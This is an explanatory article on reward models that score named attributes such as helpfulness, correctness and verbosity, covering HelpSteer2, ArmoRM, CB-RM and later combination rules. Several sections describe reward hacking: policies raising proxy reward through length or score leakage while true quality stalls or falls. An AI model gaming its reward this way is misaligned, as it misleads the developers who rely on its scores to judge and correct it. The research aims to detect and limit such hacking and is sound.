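# Attribute-decomposed and concept-bottleneck reward models for language model alignment

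## Reward models and the idea of scoring by attribute

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers use that number to train a separate language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score higher. Usually the reward model returns only this number, which does not show whether a response scored well because it was correct or merely because it was long. An attribute-decomposed reward model first scores several named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, and then combines those scores into a single number for training. A concept-bottleneck reward model is a stricter version in which the response can affect the final number only through the named scores.

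### From comparisons to a score

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for goals that people recognise more easily than they can write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The preferences are mostly comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and marks the better one.

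The step from comparisons to scores rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers item A to item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e to the power r, so that r may be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

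Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. A reward of 3.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

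To fit the scores, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its last internal state into a single number. They then train the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

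A single score per response always implies a ranking, so the formula cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. This limit motivates *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024). A more important limit for attribute-based scoring is that the annotator's mark records which response won but not why, and the fitting procedure uses whatever features of the text help to predict the mark. If longer answers won more often in the data, length will raise the score, even if no annotator cared about it.

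### Training a policy on the score

The policy starts out as the instruction-following model. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from it, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a penalty and maximise the average of

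r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where x is the prompt and y the response. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the response under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it becomes large when the policy concentrates on text that the starting model would hardly ever produce. The constant β sets the price of drifting. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied such a penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, and according to Lambert most RLHF implementations still use one in 2026. The penalty makes sense because a reward model has been right, if at all, about the kind of text that annotators compared, and far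 from that text its scores are extrapolations.

Another way to use a reward model, best-of-N sampling, requires no further training. It draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation, which makes the method convenient for experiments.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward while the quality that the reward stands for fails to improve or gets worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising an imperfect proxy must strictly lower expected performance on the true reward. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, but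 if the reward rises while quality stays flat, the policy is reward hacking in the broad sense without being over-optimised. Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains: an overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an over-optimised policy keeps improving at a task that was the wrong one to train on.

Observing the fall requires a standard that the policy is not optimised against. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy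 score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N sampling followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β) (this β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty's). Under reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. In this set-up the KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

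Their paper also addresses why the gold score falls. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise that is bounded or normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. The gold score then grows more slowly than the proxy score, but it still grows. A decline in the gold score therefore requires either heavier-tailed noise or a systematic fault in the proxy.

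More data helps only slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Intuitively, a policy with limit K can do about as well as choosing the best of e^K samples, while M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, so the smaller number sets the ceiling. The researchers then trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With noise-free labels, the peak gold gain closely followed the square root of log M, which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation (R²). By the formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 40%. The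 tests used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no reinforcement learning run and no human judges, so the exact curve may not carry over. Still, collecting more comparisons of the same kind looks like an expensive defence, which gives some reason to find out what the score is made of.

Length is the best-studied attribute; *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) counts length hacking among the most prevalent and best-documented patterns. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three preference datasets: long-form question answering with human labels (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and synthetic dialogue (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To isolate the effect of length, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the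 reward rose within each bin. These gains made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from a shift to longer responses. They also replaced the learned reward model with a formula based only on length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward.

The experiment shows that most of the reward gain on two of the datasets came from longer answers, which the reward alone could not have revealed. The policies had not necessarily become worse or learned only to ramble, since a longer answer can be more informative. The simulated judges were language models and may have favoured length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight samples gave 141 tokens and won just 48% of the time,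 so something besides length had changed. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive text.

### Splitting the score into attributes

*ODIN* (2024) describes an early remedy for length bias that splits the score between two linear heads on the same internal features, one trained to correlate with response length and the other trained not to. The length head is discarded before reinforcement learning, which almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length in the paper's experiments.

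Attribute-decomposed reward models extend the idea to any number of qualities, each with a name. The model gives a response the attribute scores c_1, c_2 and so on up to c_K, and a combination rule, usually a weighted sum, turns them into the reward:

r = w_1·c_1 + w_2·c_2 + … + w_K·c_K.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of responses A and B, and this difference also splits into parts. Attribute k contributes its weight times the difference in its scores, w_k·(c_k(A) − c_k(B)), and the contributions add up exactly to the difference in reward.

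The simplest models use the same weights for every prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider this too rigid, because safety should count for much more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it asks for help with algebra. Their model, ArmoRM, therefore uses a small gating network to compute the weights from the prompt.

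A strict concept bottleneck lets the response influence the reward only through its attribute scores. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk et al., 2025) proposes one such model, CB-RM. The weights on the scores can still be fixed or set by the prompt, and in CB-RM the prompt sets them. A model without this restriction might predict helpfulness and correctness but compute its reward directly from its internal state. Its attribute scores would then not determine the reward, and might not explain it correctly.

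For example, a reward model might score two answers to one question, a short answer A and a long answer B, using fixed weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.2 for verbosity.

| Attribute | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.1 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Verbosity | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | +0.6 |
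| Reward | | 2.9 | 3.3 | +0.4 |

B wins by 3.3 to 2.9, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 60% chance that an annotator would prefer it. The contributions show that B is a little more helpful, clearly less correct, and wins because of its length, which a developer could not see from the totals alone. If the developer sets the verbosity weight to zero, A wins by 2.7 to 2.5. The two answers tie at a verbosity weight of about 0.07. A gating network could also reverse the result. If it assigned weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for a mathematical question, A would win by 0.24.

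The main worry is what researchers call leakage, when information reaches the reward through an attribute score but isn't part of what the attribute's name means. In the same example, suppose the people who rated helpfulness favored long answers, and that B would otherwise have scored 2.6 for helpfulness. Then the +0.1 difference in helpfulness scores is made up of −0.2 for helpfulness and +0.3 for length, and the +0.3 remains when the developer sets the verbosity weight to zero. Leakage can happen even in a strict bottleneck, because the bottleneck controls which scores count but not what goes into them.

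### What a breakdown would have to deliver

Wang, Xiong and colleagues illustrate the hope behind such models with a reward that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length. A developer could notice the bias towards length and make the reward depend on helpfulness alone. The hope is that the breakdown exposes reward hacking and the raters' biases, and that developers can control what a policy learns by changing the weights. The breakdown must also stay faithful, meaning it matches what determines the reward, once a policy is optimised against it. This last requirement is the hardest to satisfy, because a policy in training will drift towards any text that raises the correctness score, including incorrect text.

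No single kind of evidence answers all of these questions. Mathematics can establish what any weighted sum must do, such as which responses no choice of weights will ever put first, but not whether a score called "correctness" tracks correctness. Rating data can show whether human scores for helpfulness already rise with length, and so whether a bias was present before any model was trained. Tests on comparisons held out of training measure how often the reward model agrees with annotators, but a model can do well for bad reasons, since length predicts many human choices. Interventions, in which an experimenter changes a weight or disables a component and checks whether the reward moves as the breakdown implies, test control and faithfulness directly, but only on responses that have not yet been optimised for the reward. Only training runs can show what happens under optimisation, and they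 need a reference evaluator, a stronger judge or reward model kept out of training, to tell real gains from false ones. If that evaluator also favours long answers, as the simulated judges on WebGPT may have done, a hacked policy can still look like an improvement.

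## How attribute scores are learned and combined

Developers of an attribute-decomposed reward model must decide how the model learns attribute scores and how to combine them into a reward. They can fix the combination weights, make them depend on the prompt, or derive them from statistics of the ratings.

### Regression heads

Where an ordinary reward model puts a single linear layer on a language model's last internal state, a model with K attributes puts K of them, which practitioners call heads. Let h(x, y) be the internal state after the model has processed prompt x and response y, a list of several thousand numbers. The score for attribute k is then

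c_k(x, y) = u_k · h(x, y) + b_k,

where training adjusts the vector u_k and the constant b_k. The training data consist of ratings instead of comparisons: an annotator gives a response, say, 4 out of 4 for correctness and 2 out of 4 for verbosity. If s_k is the rating for attribute k, the usual loss for one response is the squared error

(c_1 − s_1)² + (c_2 − s_2)² + … + (c_K − s_K)².

If the heads predict 3.5 for correctness and 3 for verbosity in this example, those two attributes add 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 to the loss. A head minimises squared error by predicting the average rating that responses of that kind receive. The correctness head therefore learns its raters' average judgment of correctness, including any habit they shared, such as rating long answers more generously when unsure.

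*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from NVIDIA, defined five attributes that several later reward models reuse. Helpfulness is the overall quality of the response. Correctness means that it includes all pertinent facts without errors, and coherence means that it is consistent and clear. Complexity ranges from basic language to text that only an expert could have written, and verbosity is the amount of detail. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on all five.

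The team put one regression head per attribute on Llama 2 13B, an open language model from Meta. They added ratings from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, so the model predicted nine labels, the five above plus quality, humor, toxicity and creativity. The model had no rule for combining these scores. The team used it to label existing responses, then fine-tuned a language model to write text matching the attribute scores given as instructions, a method called SteerLM. An earlier version of SteerLM predicted the attributes with a language model, but the team found that regression worked better.

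A year later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used such heads as a conventional reward model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B on about 10,000 pairs of rated responses. A linear layer takes the model's internal state at the end of the response and returns five numbers, one per attribute.

They give two reasons for preferring ratings to Bradley–Terry comparisons. The first is that Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. A reward of 4 on one prompt may be worse than a reward of 2 on another, which causes trouble when a policy trains on many prompts at once. Ratings use the same scale for every prompt, so a 4 for correctness is always meant to be the top mark.

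The second reason is that a model trained on comparisons can learn to score length as if it were quality. The team argues that training a head to predict verbosity helps the model separate the two. This may well help, but the squared-error loss does not force the helpfulness head to ignore length if the raters did not ignore it.

### Fixed weights

HelpSteer2 combines the five attribute scores with one weight vector per model. It uses a third vector, with only three attributes, to train policies against the 70B model.

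| Attribute | 70B model on RewardBench | 340B model on RewardBench | 70B model as training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | −0.33 | 0 |

The paper prints the 340B model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3". This is evidently a typo for 0.3, because the comma gives the weight vector one entry too many.

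Verbosity has a negative weight in both benchmark vectors. For the 70B model, one extra point of verbosity lowers the score by 0.4, as much as losing half a point of correctness. But complexity has a positive weight, so in effect the vectors penalise length only when the extra words do not also sound more expert. A response that is one point higher on both verbosity and complexity gains 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15 under the 70B model's weights and 0.14 under the 340B model's.

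The difference between the two models' helpfulness weights, 0.65 and 0.3, may mean very little. Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other changes few rankings. The second model's lower weight probably does not mean that it favors helpful responses less.

The weights came from a search for the values that scored best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. With those weights, the 70B model reached 88.8% and the 340B model 92.0%, the top score in June 2024. Tuning on the test set inflates these scores, though tuning only five weights on a test set this large can't inflate them much. More importantly for the breakdown, the weights reflect the preferences built into RewardBench, not the annotators' priorities. NVIDIA didn't deliberately make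 the verbosity penalty half the size of the correctness weight.

The training reward combines helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and leaves out complexity and verbosity. The team reports that this three-attribute score separated the chosen from the rejected RewardBench responses best. Before running PPO, they also subtracted the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by the standard deviation. Because the reward has no verbosity term to offset it, any preference for length that these heads have learned is passed on to the policy. The benchmark vector alone does not describe the reward used to train the policy.

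### Switching between safety and helpfulness

In a weighted sum with positive weights, a large enough gain on one attribute can always offset a loss on another. A developer may not want a dangerous answer to score well because it is very helpful. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a rule that prevents this in most cases. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model would have had to learn to reward both useful answers and refusals, and to distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Each model did best on test data for its own attribute.

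Both models return a number between 0 and 1. Write R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score. The combined reward is

The combined reward R equals the safety score R_s if developers have tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if R_s is below 0.15. Otherwise, R equals the helpfulness score R_h.

On the report's safety test set, 89% of the responses flagged at the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses (recall). If the test set is representative, the other 45% would get their reward from the helpfulness model alone on untagged prompts. Tagging avoids this for known risky prompts by sending them to the safety model whatever the score.

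Meta then applied the logit, log(R / (1 − R)), to undo the squashing of scores into the range from 0 to 1, and rescaled the results to a standard mean and spread ("whitening"). Its stated reasons were stability and a proper balance with the KL penalty. The logit also makes the effect of the switch easier to see. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.7. If its safety score is 0.16, its reward before rescaling is logit(0.7) = 0.85. If its safety score is 0.14, the reward is logit(0.14) = −1.8, regardless of its helpfulness score.

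The rule doesn't always put safety first, however. A safe but nearly useless answer to the same prompt, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, gets logit(0.05) = −2.9, lower than the flagged answer's −1.8. The rule compares the two scores as if they were on the same scale, although they come from separately trained models. On tagged prompts, by contrast, only R_s counts, so a flat refusal and a careful, useful answer receive different rewards only if the safety model scores them differently.

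The switch explains a single reward about as clearly as a combination rule can, because one of the two models produced the number and a developer can check which. But that model is an ordinary reward model that outputs only one number, so the switch does not show why an answer counted as helpful.

### ArmoRM: weights computed from the prompt

ArmoRM (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) scores many more attributes and weights each one according to the prompt. It builds on an earlier reward model from an overlapping team, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers froze this model and fitted a linear regression from its internal states to 19 attribute ratings. With the states saved to disk, the regression ran on a CPU using a standard statistics library.

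The ratings came from eight datasets and covered 19 attributes. HelpSteer supplied all five of its attributes. UltraFeedback, a large collection of responses that GPT-4 rated, supplied five more: an overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Of the other nine, five concerned computer code, three were general quality scores, and one was a yes-or-no safety label from BeaverTails. The rating scales differed, so the team rescaled everything to run from 0 to 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. Most responses had ratings for only a few attributes, so the regression ignored the missing ones. Some attributes appeared twice, such as helpfulness, which both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback rate. The team kept the duplicates as separate attributes because about 200 human annotators had rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback, using different rubrics.

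The argument for using ratings is that comparisons don't record how much better one response is than another. Developers convert the ratings in datasets such as UltraFeedback into comparisons. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3 both become "the second response won", although the first pair differs far more.

#### The gate

A small gating network then computes the weights. Its input is the frozen model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins. The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and its last step is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers z_1, …, z_K into positive weights that sum to 1:

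w_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so two responses to the same prompt always receive the same weights. The contributions defined earlier, weight times difference in score, therefore still add up exactly to the difference in reward. For the same reason, a policy cannot write a response that causes the gate to ignore an attribute.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the scores fixed and trained the gate on ten datasets of comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They had to multiply the reward inside the sigmoid by a scaling factor β, which starts at 100 and is adjusted during training. (This β is different from the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The factor is needed because attribute ratings lie between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1, so two rewards seldom differ by more than 1, and in practice they differ by much less. Without β, a difference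 of 1 gives a preference probability of only 73%. At β = 100, a difference of 0.02 gives 88%.

Training order matters for leakage. The attribute scores are fit to ratings by regression and then frozen, so the later preference loss can change only the weights and can't add preference information to the "honesty" score. However, the frozen model underneath had already been trained to predict preferences.

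#### Correcting for verbosity

The team found that most of the 19 attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. HelpSteer2 could give verbosity a negative weight, but a softmax can't produce one, so any mixture of length-loving attributes would inherit their bias. They therefore corrected each attribute before applying the weights:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose,

where r_verbose is the score for HelpSteer's verbosity attribute. They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If one measures correlation in the ordinary (Pearson) way, the right value is the covariance of r_i and r_verbose divided by the variance of r_verbose, which is the slope one gets by predicting the attribute from verbosity. The team used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of values. It has no such formula in general, so one has to search for λ_i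 numerically.

Putting the correction into the weighted sum shows what it does to the reward:

R = (w_1·r_1 + … + w_K·r_K) − (w_1·λ_1 + … + w_K·λ_K) · r_verbose.

The second bracket is a hidden penalty on verbosity. If the gate puts a weight of 0.6 on an attribute with λ = 0.3 and 0.4 on another with λ = 0.1, each point of verbosity lowers the reward by 0.22. On a prompt where the gate reverses these weights, the penalty falls to 0.18. ArmoRM therefore does have a negative verbosity weight, but it changes from prompt to prompt and doesn't appear in the gate's output, so a developer who looks only at the 19 gate weights will miss it. The correction holds only on average, and only for responses like those in UltraFeedback.

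#### What the benchmark showed

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues say supplied ArmoRM's frozen backbone. The benchmark's categories include "Chat Hard", which tests whether the model can tell a great response from a good one, and "Prior Sets", which contains test sets from older preference datasets and is weighted half as much as the others.

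| RewardBench category | ArmoRM | Bradley–Terry model, 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 | +10.9 |
| Prior Sets | 74.3 | 74.9 | −0.6 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 | +5.4 |

This mid-2024 result put an 8-billion-parameter model within 0.3 points of the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, which scored 89.3 with Prior Sets included. It was also well above the 84.2 scored by GPT-4 Turbo used as a judge.

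The result does not establish that splitting the score caused the improvement. ArmoRM's heads and gate were trained on several hundred thousand additional ratings and comparisons, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset of step-by-step mathematical solutions, which may account for part of the gain in reasoning. The same comparison includes another 8-billion-parameter model, trained to judge two responses side by side, that scored 85.7 without any named attributes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not report scores for versions without the gate or without the verbosity correction, so the benchmark results don't show how much either one contributes. RewardBench tests only whether the final reward ranks two responses correctly, so a model could do well even if its attribute scores mean something quite different from their names.

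### CB-RM: uncertain scores and bought labels

Like ArmoRM, CB-RM, by Laguna and colleagues, combines attribute scores using weights that depend on the prompt. The two differ mainly in where the scores come from. ArmoRM merges datasets, while the CB-RM researchers had a judge based on GPT-4o label pairs of UltraFeedback responses on ten attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For each attribute, the judge gave a number from 0 (the first response was clearly better) to 1 (the second was clearly better). Because these labels are relative, the model learns whether one response is more correct than another, but not how correct either one is.

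CB-RM has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and it needs no separate verbosity correction. It trains the scores and weights together, with equal emphasis on predicting the attribute labels and the preference. As a result, if changing the "readability" score would improve preference prediction, training will change it, even if the change has nothing to do with readability. ArmoRM's two-stage procedure avoids this problem.

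For each attribute, the model predicts a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. To compare two responses, the model subtracts their means and adds their variances. Suppose response A has a mean correctness of 1.2 with variance 0.3, and response B has a mean of 0.7 with variance 0.1. The difference has mean 0.5 and variance 0.4, so the model estimates a 79% chance that A is more correct.

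#### Choosing which labels to buy

The paper's main contribution is a method for collecting only the useful attribute labels, because labeling every pair on all ten attributes is expensive. In each round of training, the method ranks every label it could collect, such as the coherence label for pair 517, then collects the best batch and retrains the model. The batch size was 320, and the model was trained on the most recent 32,000 samples.

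The ranking that worked best uses expected information gain, the amount by which a label would reduce the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. To estimate it, one draws several plausible versions of the model and asks each for the probability p that the second response wins on the attribute. Writing H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability p, in bits,

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

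If one version says 90% and another says 10%, the average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each version on its own has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the versions disagree and the label would settle which one is right. If both versions say 50%, the gain is zero. Both are equally unsure, perhaps because the two responses are equally coherent, and a label would teach the model nothing. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative.)

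Laguna and colleagues compared ranking labels by expected information gain with three alternatives. The first chose labels at random, and the second chose those for which the predicted difference had the largest variance. The third combined that variance with the label's influence, meaning how far the reward difference moved when they forced the attribute to a fixed high or low value. Expected information gain raised concept accuracy (the share of attribute labels the model predicts correctly) fastest. The influence-based ranking came second, and ranking by variance alone made no significant difference. Preference accuracy was about the same under all four methods, over five random seeds.

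That last result is weak evidence that improving attribute scores doesn't reduce accuracy, because the researchers computed the preference labels as a linear combination of the attribute labels, "to ensure the ultimate reward model remains interpretable". A weighted sum of the ten attributes was therefore guaranteed to be the right form for the preference, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a bottleneck would lose on real human choices, which may depend on qualities outside the list. The researchers also didn't compare the model's accuracy with ArmoRM's or train a policy on its reward.

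The gains also depended on the language model that supplied the internal states. The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, which was released before UltraFeedback. With Llama 3 8B, the extra attribute labels brought little or no improvement because its internal states already correlated strongly with the attributes. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was trained on UltraFeedback. That's plausible, but a stronger language model might also represent qualities such as coherence and correctness more clearly without that training, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

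#### The objections to ArmoRM

CB-RM was partly a response to ArmoRM. Laguna and colleagues criticize ArmoRM for repeating definitions of the same attribute, relying on annotations spread unevenly across datasets, using a backbone already trained on the same preference data, not evaluating the individual attributes, and assuming that all attribute labels are available.

The objection about evaluation seems to me the most serious for anyone who wants to use the breakdown.

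ArmoRM's published results cover only the final reward, so they don't show whether the honesty head measures honesty. CB-RM does report how often its attribute predictions match the judge's labels. If the backbone's internal states already encode which response people prefer, a linear regression on them can reuse that general signal for every attribute, and the 19 scores would then overlap far more than their names suggest.

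CB-RM's complaint about repetition in ArmoRM is weaker. ArmoRM's duplicates were deliberate, and CB-RM's own list includes correctness, truthfulness and honesty, which may be hard for a single judge to tell apart. Using one judge for every label does remove the unevenness, but any bias in GPT-4o then affects all ten attributes.

### Combination rules since 2025

Newer models mostly keep the heads and change how the scores combine. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, argue that searching for weights on a benchmark, as the HelpSteer2 team did, risks leaking test data into the model, and that a gating network with several layers is too opaque to show which attributes matter. Their method, ENCORE, computes fixed weights from the ratings alone.

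They began with ten safety rules, such as avoiding discriminatory stereotypes, and had Llama 3 70B rate the responses in 70,000 preference pairs on each rule. For each rule they measured the entropy of its ratings, which is low when most responses get the same rating and high when ratings spread evenly over the scale. They also measured how often the rule's ratings picked out the response that people preferred. High-entropy rules were worse at this. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore sets

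w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / (e^(−H_1/τ) + … + e^(−H_K/τ)),

where H_k is the entropy of rule k and τ, set to 2, controls how strongly the differences count. The heads learn to predict the ratings by regression, and the weights need no further training.

The differences in weight are less striking than the correlations. Ratings with L levels have an entropy of at most log L, so at τ = 2 no rule can weigh more than √L times as much as another, or about 2.2 times on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues report that the method beat uniform weights, random weights and a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench's safety tasks.

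They also offer a proof that under the Bradley–Terry loss a rule with near-uniform ratings receives almost no weight. This can hold only if the ratings are also uninformative. A rule that correctly graded responses evenly from worst to best would have maximal entropy and be the most useful rule. The method therefore depends on a pattern among ten safety rules rated by a language model, and it could fail for an attribute such as correctness, where good ratings would probably vary widely.

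*Pragma-VL* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, describes a reward model that learns how to combine attribute scores. Two heads first learn to score helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers then freeze these heads and train a third, the "metavoter", to predict an overall weighted score from their outputs. As in ArmoRM, freezing keeps the final stage from changing the attribute scores. The breakdown stays as easy to read only if the third head is linear, because otherwise the attributes' contributions don't add up exactly to the overall score.

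Other work changes the heads. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good questions about research papers, freezes gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and gives each objective a small Transformer network instead of a linear layer. Each network takes the internal states of the last 50 tokens as input, and the paper reports that this did better than a simpler network. The networks treat ratings as categories and are trained with cross-entropy, so they output a probability for each possible rating. Such a head can give high probability to both excellent and terrible ratings, where a regression head would give a middling score. But a more powerful head can also compute things that the frozen model never represented directly, which makes it harder to tell what in the text affects a score.

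Hand-set weights are also still used. *PoEM* (2026), a study of predicting the results of reinforcement learning from existing policies, combines two of ArmoRM's 19 heads, helpfulness and safety, at 50:50, 75:25 and 25:75 without using the gate. Using the heads this way also skips the verbosity correction that ArmoRM applies after them, unless the user adds it back.

*BiasReducer* (2026) starts instead from a finished reward model and looks for named attributes inside it. It trains an encoder to represent the difference between the model's internal states for a preferred and a rejected response as a list of numbers, most of them near zero. It reserves one number for each of several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To make the length number track length, it uses both natural differences in length between responses and controlled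 rewrites that produce longer and shorter versions of the same response.

ArmoRM's correction relies on correlations in UltraFeedback, and these can't distinguish length from the qualities that tend to accompany it, such as thoroughness, whereas a rewrite can change the length and leave most of the content alone. But rewriting leaves its own traces, such as the rewriter's favourite phrases, which an encoder might mistake for the attribute. *BiasReducer* therefore has a separate term for changes that all the rewrites share, so that they do not count towards length, confidence or sycophancy.

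## What follows from the mathematics of a weighted sum

Almost every model described so far ends by adding up weighted attribute scores. Some consequences of that step follow from algebra alone and hold for any data. Others depend on assumptions about how the scores are distributed, and those assumptions may fail once a policy starts to optimise the reward.

### The exact split and what it leaves open

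The exact split into contributions requires a linear combination rule and the same weights for both responses. The weights could differ if the gate took the response as input as well as the prompt. For example, if correctness had a weight of 0.6 for response A and 0.4 for response B, and both scored 3 on correctness, it would contribute 0.6 to the reward difference even though the responses are equally correct.

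Exactness comes cheaply, however. With fixed weights and linear heads, the reward is

r = (w_1·u_1 + … + w_K·u_K) · h + constant,

which is an ordinary reward model with a single head, u = w_1·u_1 + … + w_K·u_K. One can also run this backwards. Take any ordinary reward model with head u, pick K − 1 vectors at random, name them "honesty", "clarity" and so on, and choose the last vector so that the weighted sum equals u. The breakdown is then exact for every pair of responses, and the names mean nothing.

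The same freedom shows algebraically how leakage can occur. In the earlier example, a short answer A scored 2.9 and a long answer B scored 3.3, with verbosity contributing +0.6 to B's lead. If we replace the helpfulness score with helpfulness + 0.4 × verbosity, keep its weight at 0.5, and set the verbosity weight to zero, the rewards are still 2.9 and 3.3. But the breakdown of B's lead is now +0.7 for helpfulness, −0.3 for correctness and nothing for verbosity, so a developer would conclude that length plays no part. Only the ratings used to train the heads connect each score to its name, and we cannot check that connection from the algebra.

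An exact split also doesn't predict what happens when part of the model changes. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, wrote the reward of two models as an exact sum over their internal blocks, then swapped each block's activity between a preferred and a rejected response. The rank correlation between a block's term in the sum and the effect of swapping it averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Later blocks compute from earlier ones, so swapping a block also changes the output of later blocks, which its own term leaves out. In a strict bottleneck with fixed weights, by contrast, forcing one named attribute's score up by a point changes the reward by exactly that attribute's weight. But a policy can raise a score only by writing different text, which usually changes several scores at once.

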